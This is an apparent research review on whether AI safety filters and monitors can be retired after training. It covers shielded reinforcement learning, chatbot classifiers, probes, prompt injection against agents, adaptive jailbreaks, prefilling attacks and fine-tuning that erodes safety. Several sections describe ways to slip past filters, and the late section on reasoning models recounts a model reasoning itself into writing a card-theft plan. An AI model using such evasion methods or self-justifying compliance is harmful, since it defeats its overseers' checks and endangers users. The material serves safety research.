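Developers can also change how they remove the filter. Carr, Junges and colleagues tested this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), using six small grid worlds where the agent can't see everything that matters. In one, a rover with a noisy position sensor must cross a grid without running out of fuel. In another, the agent must reach an exit while avoiding a faster robot that it can see only at close range. The filter, called a shield, tracks every state the agent might be in and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. This requires knowing which events are possible, but not how likely they are.

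The team trained agents for 5,000 episodes, where an episode is one attempt at the task and can include at most one safety violation. Some agents kept the shield throughout, and some never had it. Others had it for the first 1,000 episodes and then lost it, either at once or gradually. In the gradual version, the shield acted with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. The average numbers of violations across the six worlds were:

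| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield kept | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

The agents broke the safety rule in about 20% of episodes with no shield, 10% after sudden removal and 0.1% after gradual removal, assuming the counts after learning also cover 5,000 episodes, as they appear to. Carr and colleagues explain that an agent that suddenly loses its shield has relied on it too much and must learn to avoid some unsafe actions. With gradual removal, the agent starts to experience the consequences of such actions while the shield still prevents most of them.

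Surprisingly, 27 violations were enough. The agents may have learned the shield's rule from them, or mostly kept to safe routes that had already earned rewards. In the second case, an agent pushed off its usual route would have little learned behavior to keep it safe.

Agents whose shield was removed suddenly still committed half as many violations as agents that never had one, the opposite of what happened to the filter-only policy in CBF-RL. One reason is that Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning for up to 4,000 episodes after losing the shield, and made a mistake they could learn from in nearly half of them. Another is that the tasks were very hard to learn without help. In the world with static traps, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps, so agents found out early in training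 what success looked like.

Carr and colleagues recommend removing the shield mainly where it is too cautious, such as when entering a forbidden state "is unfortunate but not safety-critical." Their gradual method also differs from removing a safeguard from a live product in stages, because the model in a live product may not be learning from its mistakes.

Gradual removal does not always help, at least for training aids other than safety filters. *ARC* (2026) tested gradual removal on a language model that received strategy instructions during training but not in use. Keeping the instructions until the end of training gave the best average score, 29.6. Fading them out gave 27.3, and dropping them at random 20% of the time gave 27.0. These instructions guided performance rather than safety, but developers still can't assume that practicing without an aid will make a model perform best without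 it.

### When a penalty is not enough

A penalty worked well in CBF-RL but was less successful in an earlier experiment. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the video game *Snake*, in which each player tries to eat all its own apples first or make the other snake crash. At each crossing, the shield calculated the risk of a collision in the next several moves and blocked turns that were too risky. An "informed" shield also deducted 100 points for each blocked turn, the same penalty as for losing the game.

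The team tested four versions of an agent whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent. After 270,000 training steps, each version played 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without:

| Training | Average reward, shield off | Wins, shield off | Average reward, shield on | Wins, shield on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78 | 870 | 96 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalty | 39 | 698 | 93 | 906 |
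| Strict shield with penalty | 60 | 776 | 98 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalty | 45 | 741 | 97 | 925 |

The strict shield blocked any turn with more than a 1% risk of collision, while the lenient shield blocked only those with more than a 50% risk. All four agents did about equally well with the shield on, but when it was off, every agent trained with a shield did worse than the one trained without one. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent trained with a shield still needs the shield after training.

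Here the penalty raised the average reward from 39 to 60, but the agent that had learned from its own crashes reached 78. That agent was also a stronger competitor than the corresponding policy in CBF-RL, because it was docked 100 points whenever it lost a game.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the timing of the penalty may be the cause. The shield penalized a turn that might lead to a crash several moves later, whereas the unshielded agent also experienced the crash itself. The early penalty may have made it harder for the shielded agent to learn what to avoid.

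The CBF-RL penalty also gave the policy more information than the *Snake* penalty. It grew with the size of the correction, so the policy could distinguish a slight excess of speed from a serious one and learn which way to adjust. In *Snake*, every blocked turn drew the same 100-point penalty, whether its risk was just over the limit or near certainty. The *Snake* rule was also harder to learn, because the shield calculated many possible moves by an opponent, while the CBF-RL rule depends on the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle.

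Small errors probably also mattered less in CBF-RL. A robot that approaches a wall slightly too fast has broken the barrier condition but can still slow down, while a snake that enters the wrong corridor may have no way out. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it's unclear which mattered most.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did vary one factor, the weight of the penalty. They trained a simulated drone to fly a figure eight behind a filter that looked 20 steps ahead, and deducted points in proportion to the square of each correction. The drone had to stay in a space 5% smaller than the figure eight, so following the path perfectly would have broken the safety rule. The score measures how closely the drone followed the path, with a maximum of 250:

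| Penalty weight | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A developer who tuned the penalty weight with the filter on would have picked 1, which gave the best score, but that policy could barely follow the path without the filter. A weight of 10 lowered the score with the filter on by less than 2% and made the policy far less dependent on the filter, although its unfiltered scores varied widely.

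The unfiltered scores measure flight performance, not safety. Every policy broke the safety limits once the filter was off, though heavier training penalties led to fewer violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise keeping the filter even after training with a penalty.

### Work since CBF-RL

*HULK* (2026) applies the CBF-RL method to humanoid robots that walk while pushing or pulling things. It replaces the bonus for exceeding the barrier condition with a penalty for falling short, and removes both the filter and the extra reward before deployment. The paper notes that the unfiltered policy does not inherit the filter's theoretical guarantee of staying in the safe region.

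A more direct approach is to teach the policy what the filter would do in dangerous situations. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) has the filter label artificial states, most of them close to a collision, with the action it would choose. This lets the agents learn about dangerous situations without first getting into them. Each policy was then tested for 100 episodes with no filter. Among the policies that controlled the agents' acceleration, only two collided in the training scenes, and both had been trained without the method's distillation component. These two also matched the filter's labels far less closely. The results support the idea that agents need to learn about the actions and states that a filter would normally prevent them from experiencing, though success in training scenes doesn't establish safety in new ones.

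A policy trained to respect safety constraints can still break them often on real hardware when it runs without a filter. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) tested such a policy on a real H1 humanoid. The policy broke limits such as those on joint position, speed and torque about 10 times per second. Adding a filter cut this by 92%, to 0.8 per second. The result doesn't contradict CBF-RL, because many of these violations may have been slight and the policy had not trained behind this filter.

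Other researchers plan to keep the filter permanently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a filter will eventually reach the best performance that safety allows if the filter prevents every violation, restricts the agent no more than necessary, and stays on after training. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots train and operate with the same filter so that they learn to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid needless corrections. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward and relies on the filter for it. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) adapts a trained policy to a filter already in use.

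These designs make sense if the filter is permanent, but they could make the filter harder to retire. If the reward includes no penalty for unsafe proposals, the agent is trained much like the filter-only policy in CBF-RL. A developer who might want to remove the filter later should plan for this before training.

### From exact filters to language models

The problem of blocked actions can arise in language models trained with reinforcement learning. Suppose a coding agent tries to delete a database, a permission check blocks the command, and the agent completes its task another way. If the reward depends only on completing the task, training will do little to stop the agent from trying to delete databases. The agent will appear to have a perfect record with the check on, but that record is almost no evidence of what it would do with the check off.

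The problem is less likely when developers rewrite a model's training answers, because the model then learns directly how to respond to a dangerous request. This is closer to learning from a filter's labels than to training with a filter in place, so the 38.7% success rate in CBF-RL is a poor predictor of what would happen once the filter was removed.

The agents in these experiments also generally learned their tasks from scratch. A language model has already been trained on much text about dangerous actions and their consequences, so it may recognize a danger that a filter kept it from encountering. The simulations may therefore overstate how much a language model would depend on its filter.

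In other ways, the simulations probably understate the risk of removing a safeguard. The CBF-RL navigation test used random layouts, not ones chosen to make the policy fail. People who want harmful answers from a language model search for its weaknesses, and they can reuse a successful attack thousands of times. A policy that fails on 7% of random layouts could fail far more often under deliberate attack.

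The filters are also very different. A policy can't get a collision past a barrier function based on the true distance to a wall, so it can avoid the penalty only by moving safely. A language filter is usually another learned model, and it makes mistakes. Penalizing a model whenever such a filter flags its output can teach it to refuse harmless requests, or to word harmful answers in ways the filter doesn't flag. Langlois and Everitt cite a similar result from Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent supervised by a learned action filter found inputs that defeated the filter.

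## Language models tested with and without a runtime filter

The closest equivalent of these robot experiments for language models is *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), which tested a safety classifier in two ways. In one version, the classifier ran beside a chatbot as a runtime filter. In the other, the researchers used it to rewrite the chatbot's training data so that the chatbot could run without the filter, a method they call "baked-in" safety.

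The chatbot was Facebook's BlenderBot, which had 2.7 billion parameters and was trained largely on Reddit, including offensive comments. At runtime, the classifier checked both the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If it flagged either, the chatbot asked "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and suggested a random topic from a list of 1,087 harmless ones.

To distill the classifier, the team ran it over the training conversations. Wherever it flagged the last message or the reply the chatbot was meant to learn, they replaced the reply with the same change of subject. In one example, someone says they hate everyone and asks if that is acceptable. The original reply was "I accept that I hate you too," and the replacement suggests talking about Party City. Deleting such examples would have been simpler, but the chatbot would not have been trained to answer hostile messages,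 and chatbots of this kind often copy the text they are replying to.

The researchers tested the systems on 180 dialogues in which paid workers had tried to goad a chatbot into saying something offensive. Three people judged each system's next reply:

| System | Safe replies | Unsafe replies out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 55.0% | 81 |
| Distilled, trained from scratch | 68.3% | 57 |
| Distilled by fine-tuning | 75.6% | 44 |
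| Same classifier at runtime | 87.2% | 23 |
| Best classifier at runtime | 94.4% | 10 |

Fine-tuning eliminated 37 of the original chatbot's 81 failures, while using the same classifier as a runtime filter eliminated 58. Replacing the filter with the distilled chatbot would have almost doubled the number of unsafe replies on this test.

The runtime filter was probably better, but perhaps not by much, and 180 dialogues are too few to measure the gap precisely. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 19 points for the 11.6-point difference, though the true uncertainty may be smaller because both systems answered the same dialogues. The team repeated the comparison with a second classifier, trained partly on an earlier classifier's labels. The distilled chatbot then scored 78.3% and the runtime version 83.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

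There is no distilled result to compare with the 94.4% figure, because the team didn't train that classifier's decisions into a chatbot. The classifier also had an advantage on this test because it was trained on about 5,000 dialogues that workers produced in the same way as the test dialogues.

Distillation produced fewer false alarms. In ordinary, friendly conversations, the runtime filter changed the subject in 2.6% of replies, and the distilled chatbot never did. People found the filtered and distilled chatbots about as engaging as the original.

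Xu and colleagues report no test of the distilled chatbot with the filter still running. A developer would most want this comparison before retiring the filter, since it would show how many of the 44 remaining failures the filter could still catch.

### A nearly perfect automatic score

The version trained from scratch did almost perfectly on an automatic test but less well when people judged it. When it continued 2,000 Reddit conversations, a classifier flagged 0.1% of its replies, compared with 10.0% for the original chatbot. But it changed the subject in 97.2% of those conversations. The classifier flagged so few replies because a suggestion to talk about something else, such as paddleboarding, isn't offensive.

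On 2,000 conversations between paid workers, the same chatbot changed the subject only 0.4% of the time. The classifier flagged 1.1% of its replies, not far below the original's 1.8%. The chatbot seems to have learned to change the subject when a conversation read like Reddit rather than when it was dangerous. The adversarial dialogues were presumably closer in style to the paid workers' conversations, which would explain the 57 unsafe replies.

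Xu and colleagues found the same trade-off in the fine-tuned version when they varied how heavily training weighted the rewritten examples. At the lowest weight, the chatbot changed the subject in 0.2% of the Reddit conversations and the classifier flagged 7.5% of its replies. At the highest weight, the figures were 66.1% and 0.9%. A runtime filter involves a similar trade-off, but its operator can change the threshold in an afternoon without retraining the chatbot.

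Further training can also weaken trained-in avoidance. In a smaller chatbot from the same project, training on ordinary conversations alone raised the share of flagged output from 0.05% to 13.2%.

### Using one judge for training and for checking

Two years later, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), DeepMind compared training, runtime selection and the two combined in a chatbot called Sparrow. DeepMind broke good conduct down into separate written rules, asked people whether Sparrow's replies violated them, and trained models to predict those judgments. It used the predictions as a reward in reinforcement learning and, at runtime, to pick the best of eight draft answers, a method called reranking. Reranking rejects bad outputs as a filter does, except that one draft always gets through.

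Combining reinforcement learning with reranking worked best. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) reports that people who deliberately tried to make this version break a rule succeeded 8% of the time, and that the original dialogue model broke the rules about three times as often under such pressure. Reranking requires the system to write and score eight answers for each one it sends, which reinforcement learning alone avoids.

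Reranking still helped even though it relied on the same kind of judgments that had already shaped the model. The model had evidently not learned to avoid everything the judge could detect. Some of the benefit comes from having several drafts. If eight drafts fail independently and each has a 10% chance of breaking a rule, all eight will almost never break it. If the chance is 90%, all eight will break it 43% of the time ($0.9^8$), leaving even a perfect judge no good draft to choose. Reranking is much better at removing occasional slips than at fixing questions on which the model is reliably wrong.

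### Why a student with the same accuracy can make different decisions

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues used mostly image classifiers to examine whether distillation copies the teacher's decisions. They measured a student's accuracy separately from its fidelity, meaning how closely its predictions match the teacher's.

Distillation often made students more accurate, but they still disagreed with their teachers on a surprising number of images, even when a student had the same design as its teacher and could in principle have copied it exactly. Stanton and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to optimization, because training settles on a solution that differs from the teacher's. The choice of training examples also affected the mismatch, and closer copies were not always more accurate.

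Whether a filter is still useful depends more on how its errors differ from the model's than on how accurate each one is. Suppose a filter stops 90 of 100 harmful requests, and the model distilled from it also refuses 90. If both miss the same ten, the filter adds nothing and could be removed, but if they miss entirely different requests, the filter would catch all ten that the model misses. The share of the model's failures that the filter catches can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100%, even though both have the same score.

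In context distillation experiments by Ye and colleagues, some students outperformed their teachers overall. Such a student may still fail on requests that its teacher handled correctly.

### Written policies trained into the weights

Since 2025, much of the work on this kind of distillation has started from a written policy instead of a classifier. The aim is usually to avoid processing many pages of rules with every message.

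Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, generated artificial business policies of controlled difficulty and trained them into two Qwen models. The training material included paraphrases of each policy, questions about it, simulated cases and up to 30,000 worked examples. After training, a short identifier took the policy's place in the prompt, which shortened the input by up to 97.3%. Qwen3-32B then completed these shares of its tasks:

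| Test | Policy in the prompt | Policy trained in |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with one level of conditions | 82% | 80% |
| Two levels | 62% | 57% |
| Three levels | 53% | 47% |
| Three levels, some rules overridden | 53% | 25% |
| Three levels, whole policy replaced | 53% | 5% |

The model lost between 2 and 6 percentage points on the policy it had learned. When the rules changed, it did far worse and mostly failed to follow the new ones in place of those it had learned.

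The trained model also became bad at answering questions about the policy. It scored 13 out of 100, while the untrained model scored 76 when given the policy to read. The trained model's score was 59 with only 1,000 worked examples and fell as the number of examples grew. Liu and colleagues suspect that the examples hard-coded solutions to the tasks and taught the model little about the rules.

The study tested business rules rather than safety rules, and its weaker model gave a much better result. Qwen2.5-32B completed 1% of the tasks with the three-level policy in its prompt and 85% after training. Whether training a policy into a model loses anything depends heavily on how well the model could follow the written version.

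Better training may also help models handle policy updates. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) put altered rules into the prompts of models that had already learned an earlier version. Models trained with its three-stage method handled the changes better than those trained with the simpler methods used for comparison. Even so, a developer who expects a safety policy to change should test the trained model on a changed policy before removing the filter that enforces the policy.

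An average can also hide the loss. *SIRF* (2026) describes a content moderation model with its policy trained in. Its developers then trimmed the prompt by 13%, cutting redundant wording but keeping every rule. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 83.5% to 83.3%. At the strictest operating point, though, the score fell from 71.3 to 66.9, which the developers say erased about 30% of their headline gain. Safety filters often run at strict settings, so that score matters more than the overall accuracy.

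In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used a safety prompt only as an aid in training VibeThinker-3B, a small open model built for mathematical reasoning. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out a safety prompt. The model also answers some harmful requests unsafely every time, so training has no safe answers to reward for those requests. The prompt made safe answers more common during training, and the team removed it for the final test.

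Their training method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model at each step, scores the copies' answers, and moves the weights toward the changes that scored well:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\big[\,d - \lambda\,(\theta - \theta_0)\,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the current weights, $d$ is the direction that scored well, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The last term pulls the weights back toward their original values $\theta_0$, with a strength set by $\lambda$, so that the model keeps its mathematical ability.

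Without the prompt, the share of unsafe responses to 200 harmful requests fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, while accuracy on a mathematics test fell slightly, from 93.0% to 92.5%. The same method without the pull toward the original weights reduced the unsafe share to 13.8%. With GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the unsafe share was 15.2%, no clear improvement, although the GRPO run used different training data.

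So a behavior practiced with a prompt can partly persist after the prompt is removed. The results don't show how much removing the prompt weakened the behavior, because the team tested the model with and without it on different requests. They also trained each version only once and used the same model to supply the training rewards and grade the final answers.

### Training a model for a filter that will stay

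Using a filter's verdicts as a training reward can also make the model's answers harder for the filter to classify. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that a model trained only to avoid being blocked will drift toward answers that barely pass, which are the ones where the filter is least reliable.

Their argument can be put in terms of a score $t$, the filter's estimate that an answer is unsafe. The filter blocks anything at or above a threshold $\tau$. The value of showing an answer, $U_0(t)$, falls as the score rises, and the value of blocking it, $U_1(t)$, rises. If the threshold sits where the two are equal, the value of the whole system is

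$$U(t) = \max\{U_0(t),\, U_1(t)\}$$

and it is lowest exactly at $\tau$. An answer with a very low score is almost certainly worth showing, and one with a very high score is almost certainly worth blocking. Near the threshold, either decision is close to a guess.

Ball and Haupt therefore reward the model for staying away from the threshold. With the threshold $\tau$ set to 0.5, the reward is $u + |t - 0.5|$, where $u$ is a separate score for helpfulness. They trained four models this way behind the guard model Llama Guard 2, and a language model judged what users would see. The average harmfulness score fell from 0.19 to 0.04 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.14 to 0.03 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Helpfulness changed little. The main comparison is with models without this training behind the same filter, so it doesn't show how much worse a model trained only to avoid the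 filter would have been.

This method is a poor choice if the filter may be retired later. Apart from the helpfulness score, it rewards a blatantly harmful answer as much as a plainly safe one, because the filter will catch the harmful one. It can therefore raise both the model's own failure rate $m$ and the conditional catch rate $c$. Users are better protected while the filter runs, but they may be worse off than before if someone turns it off.

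### What a filter adds to a model that already refuses

BlenderBot had almost no safety training, so there were many unsafe responses for a filter to catch. Today's commercial models refuse most harmful requests by themselves. When Latif and colleagues gave three of them two standard sets of harmful requests, between 2.5% and 5.5% of the final answers were unsafe, which leaves few unsafe answers for even an excellent filter to catch. Those models may have been running behind filters, in which case their own failure rates are higher.

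The results are very different when people use jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. For the 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on a version of Claude with and without the company's first classifiers. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

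The model's training stopped only 14% of these attempts, and the classifiers caught about 95% of the rest. To match this protection without the classifiers, Anthropic would have had to cut the model's failure rate on such prompts almost twentyfold. The classifiers increased computing by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

That 95% is far above the 5% that Llama Guard 3 caught among requests another model had already answered. Much of the difference probably comes from how specialized each filter was. Anthropic built its classifiers for one narrow subject, dangerous weapons, and trained them on many synthetic examples, including disguised requests. Llama Guard 3 is a general-purpose guard that the researchers used unmodified. A filter's value thus depends more on whether it was built for the cases where safety training fails than on whether the model has had that training.

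A filter can also weaken an attack that it doesn't stop, because someone who disguises a request to evade the filter may get a worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two disguises that attackers use to get past classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. The count of unique catches excludes this benefit because the attack is still recorded as a success.

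### Filters around agents

There is less evidence on agents, and it is more mixed. The typical attack on an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads while working for a user. A filter that looks only for harmful requests from the user won't help, because the user's request is harmless.

When Anthropic began a trial of its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, in August 2025, it published test results with and without the product's safety measures. Attackers' hidden instructions succeeded in 23.6% of cases without the measures and 11.2% with them, a reduction of about half. The measures included changes to the system prompt as well as classifiers, so the figures don't isolate the effect of a filter.

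Any such figure also depends on the attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) describes attacks on 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including filters and defenses trained into the model. Attacks tailored to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero. A comparison on a fixed list of attacks can therefore overstate how well both the filter and the trained model resist attacks. To choose between them, a developer needs to test the model with and without its filter, letting attackers adapt to each setup separately.

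More elaborate checks do not reliably help agents either. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guards that use a model of the world to predict what an agent's next action will lead to. Giving the predictions more influence over the agent did not steadily improve safety. Letting them constrain the agent's actions sometimes gave useful protection, but how much varied between models and environments. These constraints could also stop the agent from finishing its task, and they made each run considerably more expensive. Such a filter might be a good candidate for retirement if tests on the agent show that it catches little.

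### The falling price of keeping a filter

For chatbots, the cost of a filter has dropped so far that one of the main arguments for removing it has lost most of its force. Cunningham and colleagues compared four generations of Anthropic's classifiers, with cost expressed relative to the oldest:

| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Production traffic refused |
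|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Light classifier, then a heavier one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The system that uses the least compute, built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, begins with a probe that reads activations from every layer of the model during text generation. Because the model has already computed those activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per word fragment for a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

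Such a probe is hard to train because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe must score the exchange as it unfolds. If two conversations share the same harmless opening and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% estimate of harm throughout that opening. Anthropic instead weighted each point in a conversation by the probe's current estimate of harm, so the harmless opening had little effect on training. During training, it also averaged the probe's output over 16 word fragments so that one odd word couldn't trigger an alarm.

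The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. For those exchanges the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The combination did better than either part alone. On a set of past attacks, the scores of the probe and the classifier were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so each could make up for more of the other's mistakes. (The comparison did not address whether the probe fails on the same requests as the model it reads.)

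In the 1,700 hours of attacks mentioned earlier, hired attackers made about 198,000 attempts on this system and found one serious vulnerability. That is the lowest rate of the four systems, but it rests on a single event. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found about four, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the attackers' questions and rewards between rounds. It is therefore safer to conclude that this system is about as strong as its predecessors than that it is stronger. A system that attackers have failed to break may also be broken later. Expert attackers working outside the bounty program found jailbreaks for the light-then-heavy system that worked across the whole set of questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

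Most of the fall in refusals did not come from the probe. The paper compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but Anthropic's rebuild of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The new rate still means 500 refusals per million queries, some of them presumably justified.

If the rebuilt old system added as much to computing costs as the original, the new one adds about 0.8%. This changes how useless a filter has to be before removing it makes sense. Let $H$ be the harm done by one harmful output, in money, and $K$ the cost of running the filter. Leaving refusals aside, the filter is worth keeping as long as

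$$N \times m \times c \times H > K$$

If $K$ falls to 3.5% of its earlier value, $c$ can fall by the same proportion. A filter that was barely worth its cost when it caught 95% of the model's failures would now be worth it at a little over 3%. Computing costs alone could justify removing the filter only if distillation had eliminated nearly all of its value. The other reasons to remove it would be wrongful refusals, delay and maintenance.

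Checks that need little computing power are also becoming available to smaller developers, who may not have Anthropic's resources. Current open guard models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* notes that they need specialized graphics chips to run at a usable speed. It proposes distilling the guard into a much smaller classifier that can run on an ordinary processor. The saving is similar to that from distilling the guard into the chatbot, but the check stays outside the model.

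*Safety Beyond the Interface* tests a probe of 12.6 million parameters on an open Llama model. On one test of harmful content, the probe scored 83.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, ahead of Llama Guard 3's 77.3. On another, it scored 82.7, slightly behind WildGuard's 84.4. It ran in under a millisecond, while the model typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to write its answer. However, the probe had an advantage because it was trained on examples from the same collections it was tested on, and its developers left adversarial prompts for later work.

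That omission matters because probes can fail when conditions change. Google tried using them to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) confirms that probes need far less computing than a language model acting as monitor, but reports that probes trained on short inputs did not generalize to long ones. Long inputs are routine for an agent working through a code repository. The developer also has to recheck the probe, and perhaps retrain it, for each new version of the model. Keeping a filter therefore takes some engineering time, even when it needs almost no computing.

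## How trained-in safety holds up when models and conditions change

The tests a developer relies on when retiring a filter cover one version of the model and one range of inputs, and both soon change. Fine-tuning, compression and new releases change the model's weights, while users bring new languages, longer conversations and new tools. Either kind of change can produce a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained and tested a system and those in which people use it. If the shift makes the model fail more often, removing the filter may do more harm than the developer expected from the tests.

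### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

Companies often fine-tune a finished model on examples from their own business. Qi and colleagues first reported that this can undo safety training even when the examples are harmless. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* shows that 100 examples can be enough. The researchers sorted Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, into 20 groups of similar items and drew 100 items from a group that asked for lists. Fine-tuning on these items raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmfulness score from 0% to 56%. The score was 69% after fine-tuning on 100 similar items from another collection, and 75% after fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples.

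This is harsher than ordinary fine-tuning because the researchers chose examples that closely resembled one another. The model also dates from 2023. The researchers also built their own safety-trained versions of Llama 2. After fine-tuning, versions whose safety examples resembled the fine-tuning task were up to 10.33% easier to jailbreak than versions whose safety examples did not. A developer who uses a product's real conversations to distill a filter into a model, then fine-tunes the model on more of them, may create this similarity and make the model easier to jailbreak.

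### Safety training may change mainly the opening words

One proposed explanation for this fragility is that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply. A model that begins "I can't help with that" will almost certainly go on to refuse, so training can produce refusals by changing little else. If an attacker forces the reply to begin with "Sure, here is", a technique called prefilling, little is left to stop the model from giving a harmful answer.

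Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, compared a safety-trained Llama model with its base model, the version before instruction and safety training. On harmful requests, the divergence $D_{KL}$ between the two models' predictions fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 within 20 word fragments. They attribute this to the way language models learn. The opening words affect the prediction of every later word, so the weights behind them receive corrections from the whole reply, while the last words contribute only their own corrections. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that a related cause is the model's existing tendency to continue a reply in the direction it has begun, which leaves training little to correct later in the reply.

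The comparison with a base model is imperfect because the two models also differ in training unrelated to safety. Most of the tokens to which the base model still assigned a higher probability were formatting and punctuation. A better test is whether changing the later words makes the model safer. Bach and colleagues ran both models side by side and lowered the probability of tokens that the base model rated as more likely than the other model did. The success rate of prefilling attacks then fell from 47.5% to 0.2%.

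Running two models for every reply takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a similar penalty into the weights. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 23.0% to 0.5%. An earlier training method from Qi and colleagues had already reached 0.8%, so developers can probably fix much of this weakness in training.

Shallowness is also a matter of degree. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each word fragment $y_t$ of an unsafe reply to a request $x$:

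$$\delta(t) = \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability for the fragment, before or after safety training, given everything that precedes it. Between the 20th and the 100th fragment, the average was 3.3 for the baseline method and 9.0 for a method that presents the training examples in stages. With natural logarithms, 3.3 means that a typical fragment became about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 means about 8,000 times less likely. Even the baseline method therefore changed the model's probabilities beyond the opening.

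A model's activations may still indicate that a reply is harmful even when the model fails to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through a reply, the activations at that marker clearly separate harmful replies from harmless ones. A probe could use those activations to detect harmful replies that the model doesn't stop.

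### Reasoning training and deliberative alignment

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers usually produce them by training an ordinary model on mathematics, science or programming problems. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, ICLR 2026) found that this harmless training can make models far more willing to comply with harmful requests. Yong and Bach gave 313 such requests to several open models, which gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before reasoning training and 60% to 95% of the time afterward. The threshold for a harmful answer was low, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. One model, s1.1, had trained on only 1,000 examples.

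In many cases the models reasoned their way into answering harmful requests. Asked for a plan to steal credit card details from a shop's customers, one model noted that card theft is a serious crime, supposed that the user might be a security professional testing defenses, and wrote the plan. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found it in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers. The models could still recognize harm, since they classified 95% to 99% of the same requests as unsafe when asked directly.

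Adding a little safety data prevented most of the damage. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1 from the same starting model, adding 50 safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning examples. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on mathematics and science. However, about 37% of its safe replies still contained self-jailbreaking sentences, in which the model made excuses for the request before refusing it anyway. This suggests that its refusals could be easier to overturn than the refusal rate implies.

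In each of the 50 examples, a model reasoned over a written safety policy before answering. Training on such examples is the core of deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024. A capable reasoning model receives a request and the relevant policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A reward model filters the results, and the developer deletes the policy from the remaining examples. The student model then learns to produce the reasoning and the answer from the request alone, so it learns reasons for refusing as well as the refusal itself.

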